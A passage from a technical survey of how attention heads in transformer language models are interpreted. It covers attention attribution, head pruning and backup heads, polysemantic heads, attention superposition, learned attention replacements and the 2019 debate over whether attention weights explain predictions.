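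Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method in two ways and named the result ACC++. First, each candidate signal is one component's output along one singular direction. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, that gives about 9,000 candidates on each side. Second, the method uses the actual attention weight instead of relative attention. It estimates each candidate's effect on the weight, then removes the candidates one at a time, starting with the one with the largest effect. It recomputes the softmax after each removal and stops when the weight falls below a threshold.

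In the "Aunt Sally smiled" example, removing the mark at "Sally" would lower the weight from 0.948 to 0.25. If that is below the threshold, the mark is the signal. The method then applies the same test to the attention of the previous-token head that wrote the mark. Repeating this produces a graph of the whole circuit for one prompt, with only one run of the model and no sparse autoencoder.

The table compares the average number of links per prompt for the two versions on the indirect-object task. The last column gives the share of ACC++ signals that passed a test of whether their descriptions are meaningful.

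| Model | Links, original method | Links, ACC++ | Signals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 small** | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| **Pythia-160M** | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For this test, a language model wrote a short description of each signal based on pairs of tokens where the signal was strong. A language model then used the description to try to tell such pairs from random ones, and the signal passed if the model did better than chance. Passing shows that a signal has some consistent meaning, but the description may still be vague or partly wrong.

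Franco and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name is "Kelly", the second of the two. Four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that the method labels "second item in a parallel pair". One of the S-inhibition heads writes the same feature at the final "to". A name mover in layer 9 matches the feature at "to" with the one at "Kelly" and attends to "Kelly".

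This belongs to the fourth term of the expansion, in which earlier heads contribute to both the query and the key. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the queries because they expected the keys at the correct name, which comes early in the sentence, to contain little information about the task. The new result suggests the keys matter too, at least in sentences of this form. When the correct name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, the same name mover receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structures.

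The same heads can therefore appear in two circuits but respond to different information in each. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many components but used partly different signals. Closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this comparison covered only six pairs of languages.

MLPs can also write the signals. Franco and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the final "is", the MLP in layer 17 writes a feature that leads a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas" and retrieve "Austin". The method does not trace what caused the MLP to write that feature. The results also depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose by a rule of thumb.

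### What frozen attention leaves out

Other methods hold attention fixed instead of explaining it, as Elhage and colleagues did when they measured the effect of virtual heads. When the attention weights are held at their recorded values, each head's output is linear in the residual stream, because the weights no longer change with it.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs of how a model reaches a prediction. They replace the MLPs with a network of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of separate contributions from earlier parts of the model. Without freezing, one feature's contribution would depend on the strengths of others, through the dot product and softmax that set the attention weights.

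Freezing attention also keeps the number of links manageable. About a hundred features are active at each position, so explaining a single attention score could require around 10,000 pairs of features, and each head has a score for each pair of positions. Even with frozen attention, a graph often has tens of thousands of links after the researchers remove the unimportant ones.

In "the cat slept", the noun-matching head from earlier sections gives "cat" a weight of 0.909. Suppose it also copies an "animal" feature from "cat", and we remove only the "noun" feature. With frozen attention, the copied "animal" feature stays at 0.909 of its strength. In the actual head, all three scores become 0, so the weight on "cat" drops to 0.333 and the copied feature drops with it. If we freeze attention, we therefore attribute none of that loss to the "noun" feature.

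Virtual heads had little effect in the two-layer model, but they involve only value composition. Key composition was essential to the induction heads in the same kind of model.

On some prompts, the omission matters little because the interesting computation happens elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues found that on others it makes the graph nearly useless. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, their graph links "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model chose that word. In another example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, yet the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show.

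Frozen attention also leaves out part of the explanation for the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. It shows that the model answers "B" because of features at option B, but not how the model selected that option. QK attribution explains the selection by the "correct answer" match described earlier, which is stronger when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys at option B and strengthened it at option A or C, which changed the model's answer.

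## How heads in a layer share, duplicate and combine work

In the circuits of the previous section, heads in one layer affect heads in later layers. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other this way, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. The layer then adds up their outputs.

### Adding and averaging

If w^h_ij is the attention weight of head h from position i to position j, and OV_h is that head's OV matrix, the layer writes:

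output_i = Σ_h Σ_j w^h_ij OV_h x_j

Diagrams of transformers often show the heads' results joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) note in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that this is equivalent to summing over heads, because the large matrix splits into one block per head. A single attention map therefore belongs to one term of the outer sum, which has 12 terms in GPT-2 small and 128 in the largest Llama 3 model.

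Attention rollout and many other methods average the attention maps across a layer's heads. Suppose one head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another attends to them with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 and 0.5, which makes the layer look as if it has no preference, although each head strongly favors one token. Whether the average describes the layer's output depends on the two heads' OV matrices.

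| OV matrices | Total weight on token 1 | Total weight on token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Opposite** | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Unrelated** | No single number | No single number |

If the matrices are identical, the layer treats the tokens equally, and the average is correct apart from a factor of 2. If one matrix is the negative of the other, the layer writes the difference between the tokens. If the matrices are unrelated, one head might copy whether a word is singular, mostly from token 1, and the other whether a word names an animal, mostly from token 2. Two heads with the same map and opposite matrices would cancel out, however sharp the map looked.

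GPT-2 small has heads that partly cancel in this way. In the indirect-object circuit, name movers attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues also found two negative name movers, which attend to names in the same way but make the model less likely to predict them. They checked what each head writes by multiplying name vectors by its OV matrix and looking at the five tokens the result favoured most. The original name was among these five more than 95 percent of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When they repeated the test with the sign of the matrix reversed, the name was among the five 98 percent of the time for the negative name movers and 12 percent for an average head.

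Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training penalty when they are wrong. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports one such head in GPT-2 medium and suggests that it may be more selective, lowering the wrong name's score without working against the other heads.

### The pruning experiments of 2019

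In 2019, two groups of researchers tested how many of these parallel heads a model needs. They worked mostly with translation models and scored them with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human translations.

Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model that scored 36.05. They removed, one at a time, each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. Most layers could do without every head except their best one, but the score fell by 13.56 points when only one head was left in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence.

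Nearly every encoder head could be removed by itself with little effect, but removing many heads from the whole model together did more damage. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the prediction error was to each one, then removed them without retraining, starting with those it was least sensitive to. The translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads without a noticeable drop in performance, and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another could lose about 40 percent. Performance dropped sharply when more heads were removed.

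Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed most of the encoder heads from translation models. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. An English-to-Russian model trained on a standard translation dataset lost only 0.15 BLEU points when it kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads. A model trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 points when it kept 4 of its 48.

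Despite these figures, the removed heads may have been doing useful work. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they removed heads, so the remaining heads could take over some of that work. They kept the decoder, which writes the translation, fixed so that the work couldn't move there. They also pruned only the encoder's self-attention. Michel and colleagues found that the attention between the translation and the source sentence depends much more on having many heads.

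The heads that survived longest had recognisable functions. Some attended to a neighbouring word, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, it still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. They criticised earlier studies for averaging the maps or looking only at the largest weights, because both approaches hide the differences between heads. The sharpness of a map is also an unreliable guide to a head's importance. The rare-word head was the most important in its layer according to relevance propagation, but its largest attention weight was low on average.

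A more recent theoretical model, in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), gives one reason why spare heads might exist. A small attention layer had to find one relevant token using a few hidden features. After training, about one head per feature was enough, and the rest could be removed. With ordinary softmax, the unneeded heads still had to attend to something, so their attention maps showed weight on irrelevant tokens.

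### Why removing one head can understate its role

A head can be important even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. The model gets the answer wrong only if it loses both, so someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Wang and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that a proposed circuit should still match the model after one removes the same parts from the circuit and the model.

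Wang and colleagues discovered by accident that some heads take over when others are removed. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they removed all the known ones at once. The model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had begun to copy the name. They picked out the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied them, and the other two mostly copied the subject.

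Wang and colleagues guessed that this resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Then they measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the token the model had originally preferred. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more. Late MLPs, which tend to lower the preferred token's score in the intact model, lowered it less when the output of the attention layer that had been raising it was replaced.

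The table uses invented numbers to show how both effects hide a component's importance. Each number is a direct contribution to the correct token's score.

| | Intact model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Removed component** | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| **Later attention layer** | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| **Later MLPs** | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| **Everything else** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The component contributes 3.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.9 because later layers restore 2.1. That is 70 percent of its contribution, about the share that McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The balance between the two effects depended on depth. When they replaced the output of layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

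The direct contribution of early layers understates their importance. Removing them had large effects although they contributed almost nothing directly, because later layers depend on their output. A small direct contribution is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, as is a small effect from removing it.

Compensation may also explain why Kamath and colleagues had to change so many heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally" after "Aunt". They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it. If so, the unmodified model's attention maps would not show which heads would compensate.

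### Is compensation a reaction?

Some of what is called "backup" or "self-repair" can happen without any part of the model staying idle until another fails, although the terms suggest otherwise. Just before the final step, the model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size. If removing a head makes that vector shorter, the rescaling magnifies everything that remains, including any other contributions to the same answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the effect to this rescaling and part to a few late MLP neurons, and concludes that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

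Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of this compensation has a single explanation. In their view, the compensating parts already oppose the removed part in the intact model, and the removal only releases that opposition. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the judgement. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so the researchers could gradually move these neurons from their values on one statement to their values on the other.

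They call the setting the dose, λ. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 when the neurons have the values of the opposite statement. In this range, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1. The component contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 at the halfway point and 2 after the full exchange. The intermediate settings show that it responds in proportion throughout, but someone who compared the intact model with only one altered version would think the component had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ_r a counterweight.

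Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at two further settings, typically to within 9 percent of each component's response range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in the cases where they checked for it.

Most of this evidence concerns single neurons or directions, chosen because their outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. To test whole heads, the researchers returned to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much of the backup in that circuit is a permanent relationship between heads. It leaves three heads unexplained, though, and nobody has yet shown how far the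 law extends to ordinary text.

The same analysis shows that "removing" a component can mean quite different changes in different studies. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes what distinguishes the statements. Setting it to 0, a common way to remove a component, corresponds to a dose of −4. This is far beyond the value for the false statement, and counterweights may respond strongly to it.

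### One head with several jobs

Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant heads. They point out that heads are more likely to look redundant in a study of a single task, since heads that do the same thing there may differ elsewhere. Induction heads, for example, predict the next word in repeated text, but in their circuit they mostly supply the position of a repeated name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* similarly concludes that part of the circuit has the more general job of copying from a list of possible options.

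Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had described as measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one and computes the line's length with help from character-counting heads in the previous layer. On ordinary text, the head also performs two unrelated tasks. It joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and it joins the two tokens of a year, though it attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, as an earlier section described.

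These three jobs account for most of the texts in which the head is active. They form separate clusters in plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. As a more direct test, they propose finding weights for three heads that each do one of the jobs and checking whether the three heads together reproduce the original head's output.

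Neurons in an MLP are often polysemantic too, but each neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write in many directions, so the line-width head could use different ones for years, words and lines. A later layer could then distinguish them from this head's output alone.

In the multiple-choice question about World War II, one head attends to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature. Calling it an answer-selection head would be misleading, because Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions in the texts where it attends most strongly. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud with no clusters. It matched features unrelated to multiple choice in a text about classifying sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers.

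Still, the examples are similar in that the key marks some content as relevant, the query indicates that the model is about to produce content with that mark, and the head copies the content. "Correct answer" and other features that mark relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but become similar once the head multiplies them by its key matrix. When Luger and colleagues made the same comparison for the year-joining job of the line-width head, the most similar features were all about years.

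Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text. Whether a head has one job or several can therefore depend on how broadly a job is described, particularly in the middle layers, where heads match abstract features rather than words.

### One job across several heads

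A job can also extend over several heads, which makes it difficult to find by analysing each head separately. The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids this problem by treating the heads of a layer together. Software normally stores the heads' query matrices as one large matrix and their key matrices as another, and the method splits each of these into rank-1 pieces. A piece of the query matrix reads one number from the residual stream along a direction v and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the queries. That vector has a section u^h for each head h, so one piece can affect every head in the layer.

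If we leave out rotary encoding and the division by √d_head, query piece c and key piece c′ together add this amount to the score in head h:

(v_c · x_i) (u^h_c · u^h_c′) (v_c′ · x_j)

Only the middle factor differs between heads. If the two pieces have values of 2 and 1 for the text, and the middle factor is 1.5 in one head and 0.5 in another, the pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 1 in the second.

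The model must still work no matter which of the unnecessary pieces the method removes. This requirement makes the method less likely to produce many narrow pieces that each fit a few texts. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

The main decomposition of a small four-layer model with six heads per layer uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 are necessary at any one position. In the second layer, several heads attend to the previous token, including one that puts about 60 percent of its attention there and that an analyst would naturally label the previous-token head. The query piece behind this attention is necessary at 96.7 percent of tokens, and the key piece at 99.8 percent. In most of the heads, this pair contributes most to the attention score at short distances.

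As mentioned earlier, removing the query piece reduced attention to recent tokens. This happened in every head that had attended to them strongly, so the heads share a single mechanism and don't just happen to have similar attention maps.

The heads mostly read different information from the previous token, so together they may copy more of it than a single head could. The researchers consider the evidence for this weak.

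The same query piece also matches a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This makes different heads, including the one that looks like a previous-token head, attend to such boundaries at different distances. So one head takes part in several jobs and shares each of them with other heads.

The decomposition is an approximation. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the method marked as necessary, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces that made the model's predictions collapse. These problems matter less for the previous-token result, which depends on the effect of removing one particular piece.

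### Attention superposition

Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each feature over many of them. Attention superposition would be the equivalent for heads. In May 2026, a month after Bushnaq and colleagues released their results, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition exists but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

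The two statements are compatible because the researchers mean different things. Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear from a few heads together. They exclude a group of heads that jointly work out where to break lines, because each head makes sense by itself. The previous-token behaviour probably wouldn't count either, because although several heads share it, anyone could recognise it from the map of the strongest one.

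The experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues shows that one computation extends over several heads. They don't call this superposition, a term they reserve for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. Extending over several heads is necessary for superposition in either sense, but not sufficient.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, adds indirect evidence from a larger model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer, first letting each learned feature use a mixture of heads and then restricting each feature to one head. The restricted replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret, and more of them linked seemingly unrelated words. Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate reason to believe in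 attention superposition and ask readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting. The result suggests that single heads are the wrong units for many behaviours, but it doesn't identify a behaviour that meets the stricter standard.

### Learned replacements for heads

Heads may be the wrong units, so Jermyn and colleagues first tried to train a layer with many more heads, each as simple as possible, to imitate the original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. Three less ambitious methods have worked better.

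An attention-output autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the sum of what a layer's heads write, so it can find a feature that several heads produce together. It is fairly easy to train, since it needs only one position at a time. But it shows only where the information arrives, and the heads that contribute to a feature can change from prompt to prompt.

A multi-token transcoder, the replacement used in the experiment on superposition, also shows where the information comes from. It detects a feature at one position, moves it to other positions using the model's own attention maps, and writes the result there. For each feature, it mixes the heads' maps using a fixed weight learned for each head, whereas an ordinary average uses the same mixture for everything the layer moves. The weights can be negative. For the two heads from the beginning of this section, weights of 1 and −1 would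 give a combined attention weight of 0.8 on one position and −0.8 on the other. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that combine the current token positively and the previous one negatively, though they aren't sure what these features are for.

Neither method explains why the original heads attend where they do. Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, replaces the original attention maps as well. It learns new query and key matrices, each shared by a group of features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a version of Lorsa for Qwen3-1.7B from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. This version adds Lorsa features to graphs of the model's computation. A user can see each feature's attention pattern and the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to it.

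| | Source of the attention pattern | Link to the original heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention-output autoencoder** | The model's own maps, already applied | Varies with the prompt |
| **Multi-token transcoder** | A mixture of the model's own maps | Fixed for each feature |
| **Lorsa** | New query and key matrices | None |

An explanation of a Lorsa pattern therefore describes the replacement, and applies to the original model only if the two work in the same way.

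In all three methods, each feature writes along a single direction. This separates the jobs of a polysemantic head if they use different directions, and it can combine a job shared by several heads into one feature. However, it splits up jobs that need many directions. An induction head follows one simple rule, copying whatever token it finds, but these methods divide it into many features for different tokens. Jermyn and colleagues saw this in their transcoder, where groups of induction features had almost identical mixtures of heads and differed only in what they copied.

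Jobs may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the values of the heads in layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers to reach the same accuracy. Even a complete account of how the heads in one layer combine could therefore split up jobs that span several layers.

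## Tests of whether attention weights explain outputs

The earliest tests of whether heavily weighted words are responsible for a model's output led to a dispute in 2019. They mostly used recurrent networks, then a common choice for classifying text. Such a network processes a text word by word and carries information from one word to the next, so the vector it produces for each word also reflects the words around it. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

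### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weight to other words should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on seven binary classification tasks, several question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

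The other measures of importance were leave-one-out scores and the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with the attention weights, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranges cover the two classes of a task. The last column is for a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

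| | Recurrent, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short film reviews** | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| **Hockey or baseball posts** | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| **Type of anaemia in hospital records** | 0.46–0.47 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 |
| **Questions about CNN articles** | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Attention weights agreed much better with gradients and leave-one-out scores when earlier layers had not mixed information between words, so much of the mismatch seems to arise before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace also caution that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth for importance. *Order in the Court* (2021) later compared explanation methods on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, and concluded that agreement between methods is a poor test unless the correct explanation is known. In Jain and Wallace's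 2019 experiments, however, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

For the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In many texts the prediction barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. One negative film review had a large weight on "waste" and a predicted score of 0.01, where 1 is fully positive. Shuffling its weights typically changed the score by 0.006.

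"Attention is not Explanation" searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. It measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum. In one film review, the new weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste".

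Attention weights can change a lot with little effect on the prediction, as an invented example shows. The final layer in effect reduces each word's vector to one number, and the prediction depends on the average of these numbers, weighted by attention. Suppose the recurrent network has spread a review's negative tone over three words, whose numbers are −4.2, −4.0 and −3.8. However attention is divided among them, the probability of a positive review stays between 0.015 and 0.022. If instead the word "waste" had −4 and the other words had 0, reducing the weight on "waste" from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise the probability from 0.03 to 0.40.

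When a model had to detect diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, changing its attention weights on positive cases changed its predictions considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are very reliable evidence of the disease.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, checking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten categories. Some models had one attention layer over words, and others had a further layer over sentences. Serrano and Smith removed weights from each model's last attention layer and rescaled the rest to sum to 1.

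Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights differed greatly in size. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted category for 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset. This may be partly because several sentences in a text indicate the same category.

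Serrano and Smith ranked attention weights by importance and removed them in that order until the model's chosen category changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradient or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

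### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, and that finding another doesn't make it false.

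Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to recurrent networks on the two-way classification tasks. The first test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On the two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. Arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they dropped those tasks from the later tests.

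The second test in "Attention is not not Explanation" measures how much the weights vary, without any attempt to manipulate them, across eight more models that differ only in their random starting values. The weights stayed much the same on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

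In the third test, a simpler network that sees each word in isolation has to use attention weights taken from another model. If those weights pick out informative words, they should improve the network's predictions. The fourth test trains a complete adversary, a second recurrent model that has to match the original's predictions with attention weights that differ as much as possible. The table shows F1 scores for both kinds of network, including the simpler network with an adversary's weights.

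| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recurrent, learned** | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| **Recurrent, equal** | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| **Simple, equal** | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| **Simple, its own learned** | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| **Simple, from the recurrent model** | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
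| **Simple, from an adversary** | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with attention weights from the recurrent model than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with weights from an adversary, except on the anaemia task, where most of the data belong to one class. The recurrent model's ordinary weights are therefore not arbitrary.

The adversaries also support part of the original criticism. Some had attention weights that diverged from the original model's by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, yet their F1 scores were within 0.01 of the original's. So whole trained models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, even when the weights aren't chosen separately for each text. Tests with the simple network can't show which weights correctly describe the computation of the model they came from. An adversary may have moved the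 useful information to unusual positions and attended to it there. Its weights would then describe its own computation correctly but still lead a network that processes each word separately to wrong predictions.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain an output depends on what one wants from an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing attention weights with the words people have marked as important, but this doesn't measure faithfulness. For example, the attention map for the capybara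 sentence made it plausible that the GPT-2 head finds adjectives, but the head attends to the previous token, whatever it is.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the model or its input. According to Kadem and Zheng, removing the parts that an explanation marks as important should do much damage, and removing the other parts should do little. They point out that both requirements assume a part's importance doesn't depend on which other parts are present. This assumption fails when one attention head compensates for the removal of another.

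*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) applies the first requirement to a model with attention over the sentences of a legal case. It checks the model's explanations by removing the sentences with the highest scores and observing how the predictions change. A change shows that those sentences mattered, but other sentences may have mattered as much.

The 2019 figures are a poor guide to the size of these effects in a transformer. Most of the recurrent models had one set of attention weights, directly before the output. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of attention maps, and the residual stream carries information past each of them. Changing one map may therefore affect the output less, because information can reach it by other routes, or more, because the change alters the queries and keys of later layers. Serrano and Smith listed multi-head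 attention and self-attention as untested.

Mixing is also a problem in transformers, since every position contains information from other positions after the first layer. The scoring formula probably didn't cause the 2019 results, because Jain and Wallace found similar ones with the scaled dot product that transformers use.

### Different maps for the same task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a task with a known solution. In a Dyck language, every bracket must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A program can check this by keeping a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last one when the matching bracket arrives. If a transformer worked the same way, its attention map would be easy to read, because each position would attend to the last bracket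 still open. Earlier research had found such maps.

Wen and colleagues proved that a model doesn't need them. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. To predict perfectly on texts of any length, the second layer must satisfy what they call the balance condition. Let o and c be the vectors of an opening bracket and its closing partner, and let x and x′ be the vectors of any two closing brackets that attend to them. Then:

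(x − x′)ᵀ QK (o − c) = 0

The difference between the scores of o and c must be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them, so the ratio of their weights is fixed. The value vectors can then have lengths that make the two contributions cancel.

A completed pair of brackets has no effect on which brackets may come next. If each pair left even a small remainder in the head's output, the remainders in a text with enough completed pairs would overwhelm the information about the bracket still open, and the model could no longer predict the correct closing bracket.

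Equal attention to every position satisfies the condition. Suppose that in the text "[()", "[" contributes a vector a, "(" contributes b and ")" contributes −b. With equal weights, b and −b cancel, leaving only a, which the MLP can use to determine that "]" would be a valid next bracket. The attention map shows no sign of the stack because the value vectors carry the information about which brackets are open. When Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to equal weights, accuracy was above 99 percent.

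They then used ordinary training on two-layer models with one head per layer, starting from 40 random points and using texts of fewer than 28 brackets. Every model they report reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but the attention maps differed greatly and most didn't resemble a stack. On one test text, the average squared difference between two models' maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights. When they restricted the first layer to bracket type and depth, the difference dropped to 0.24, so the variety depends partly on how constrained the rest of the model is.

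The balance condition predicted performance better than the appearance of the attention map did. On texts of 400 to 500 brackets, models that came closer to meeting the condition were more accurate, and adding a training penalty to encourage balance improved accuracy further.

These results concern small models and an artificial language, and Wen and colleagues don't deny that attention maps can be readable. They also don't show that a trained model's map could be changed without harm, since each model's values had adapted to its own map. The results do show that a model's task doesn't determine its attention map, because a model that has learned to match brackets need not attend to the bracket it must close. Examining weight matrices one at a time doesn't solve this problem. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can share any one chosen weight matrix and still compute different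 functions.

### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

The 2019 experiments measured how well attention correlated with other explanations. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the differences mathematically for a small text classifier. The classifier has one attention layer with several heads, a single attending position and a linear final layer, but no residual connection or MLP.

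For one head, let w_t be the weight on position t, v_t its value, v̄ the weighted average of all values, q the query, and u the vector with which the final layer reads the head's output. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the word vector at t is:

w_t W_Vᵀ u + (w_t / √d_head) (u · (v_t − v̄)) W_Kᵀ q

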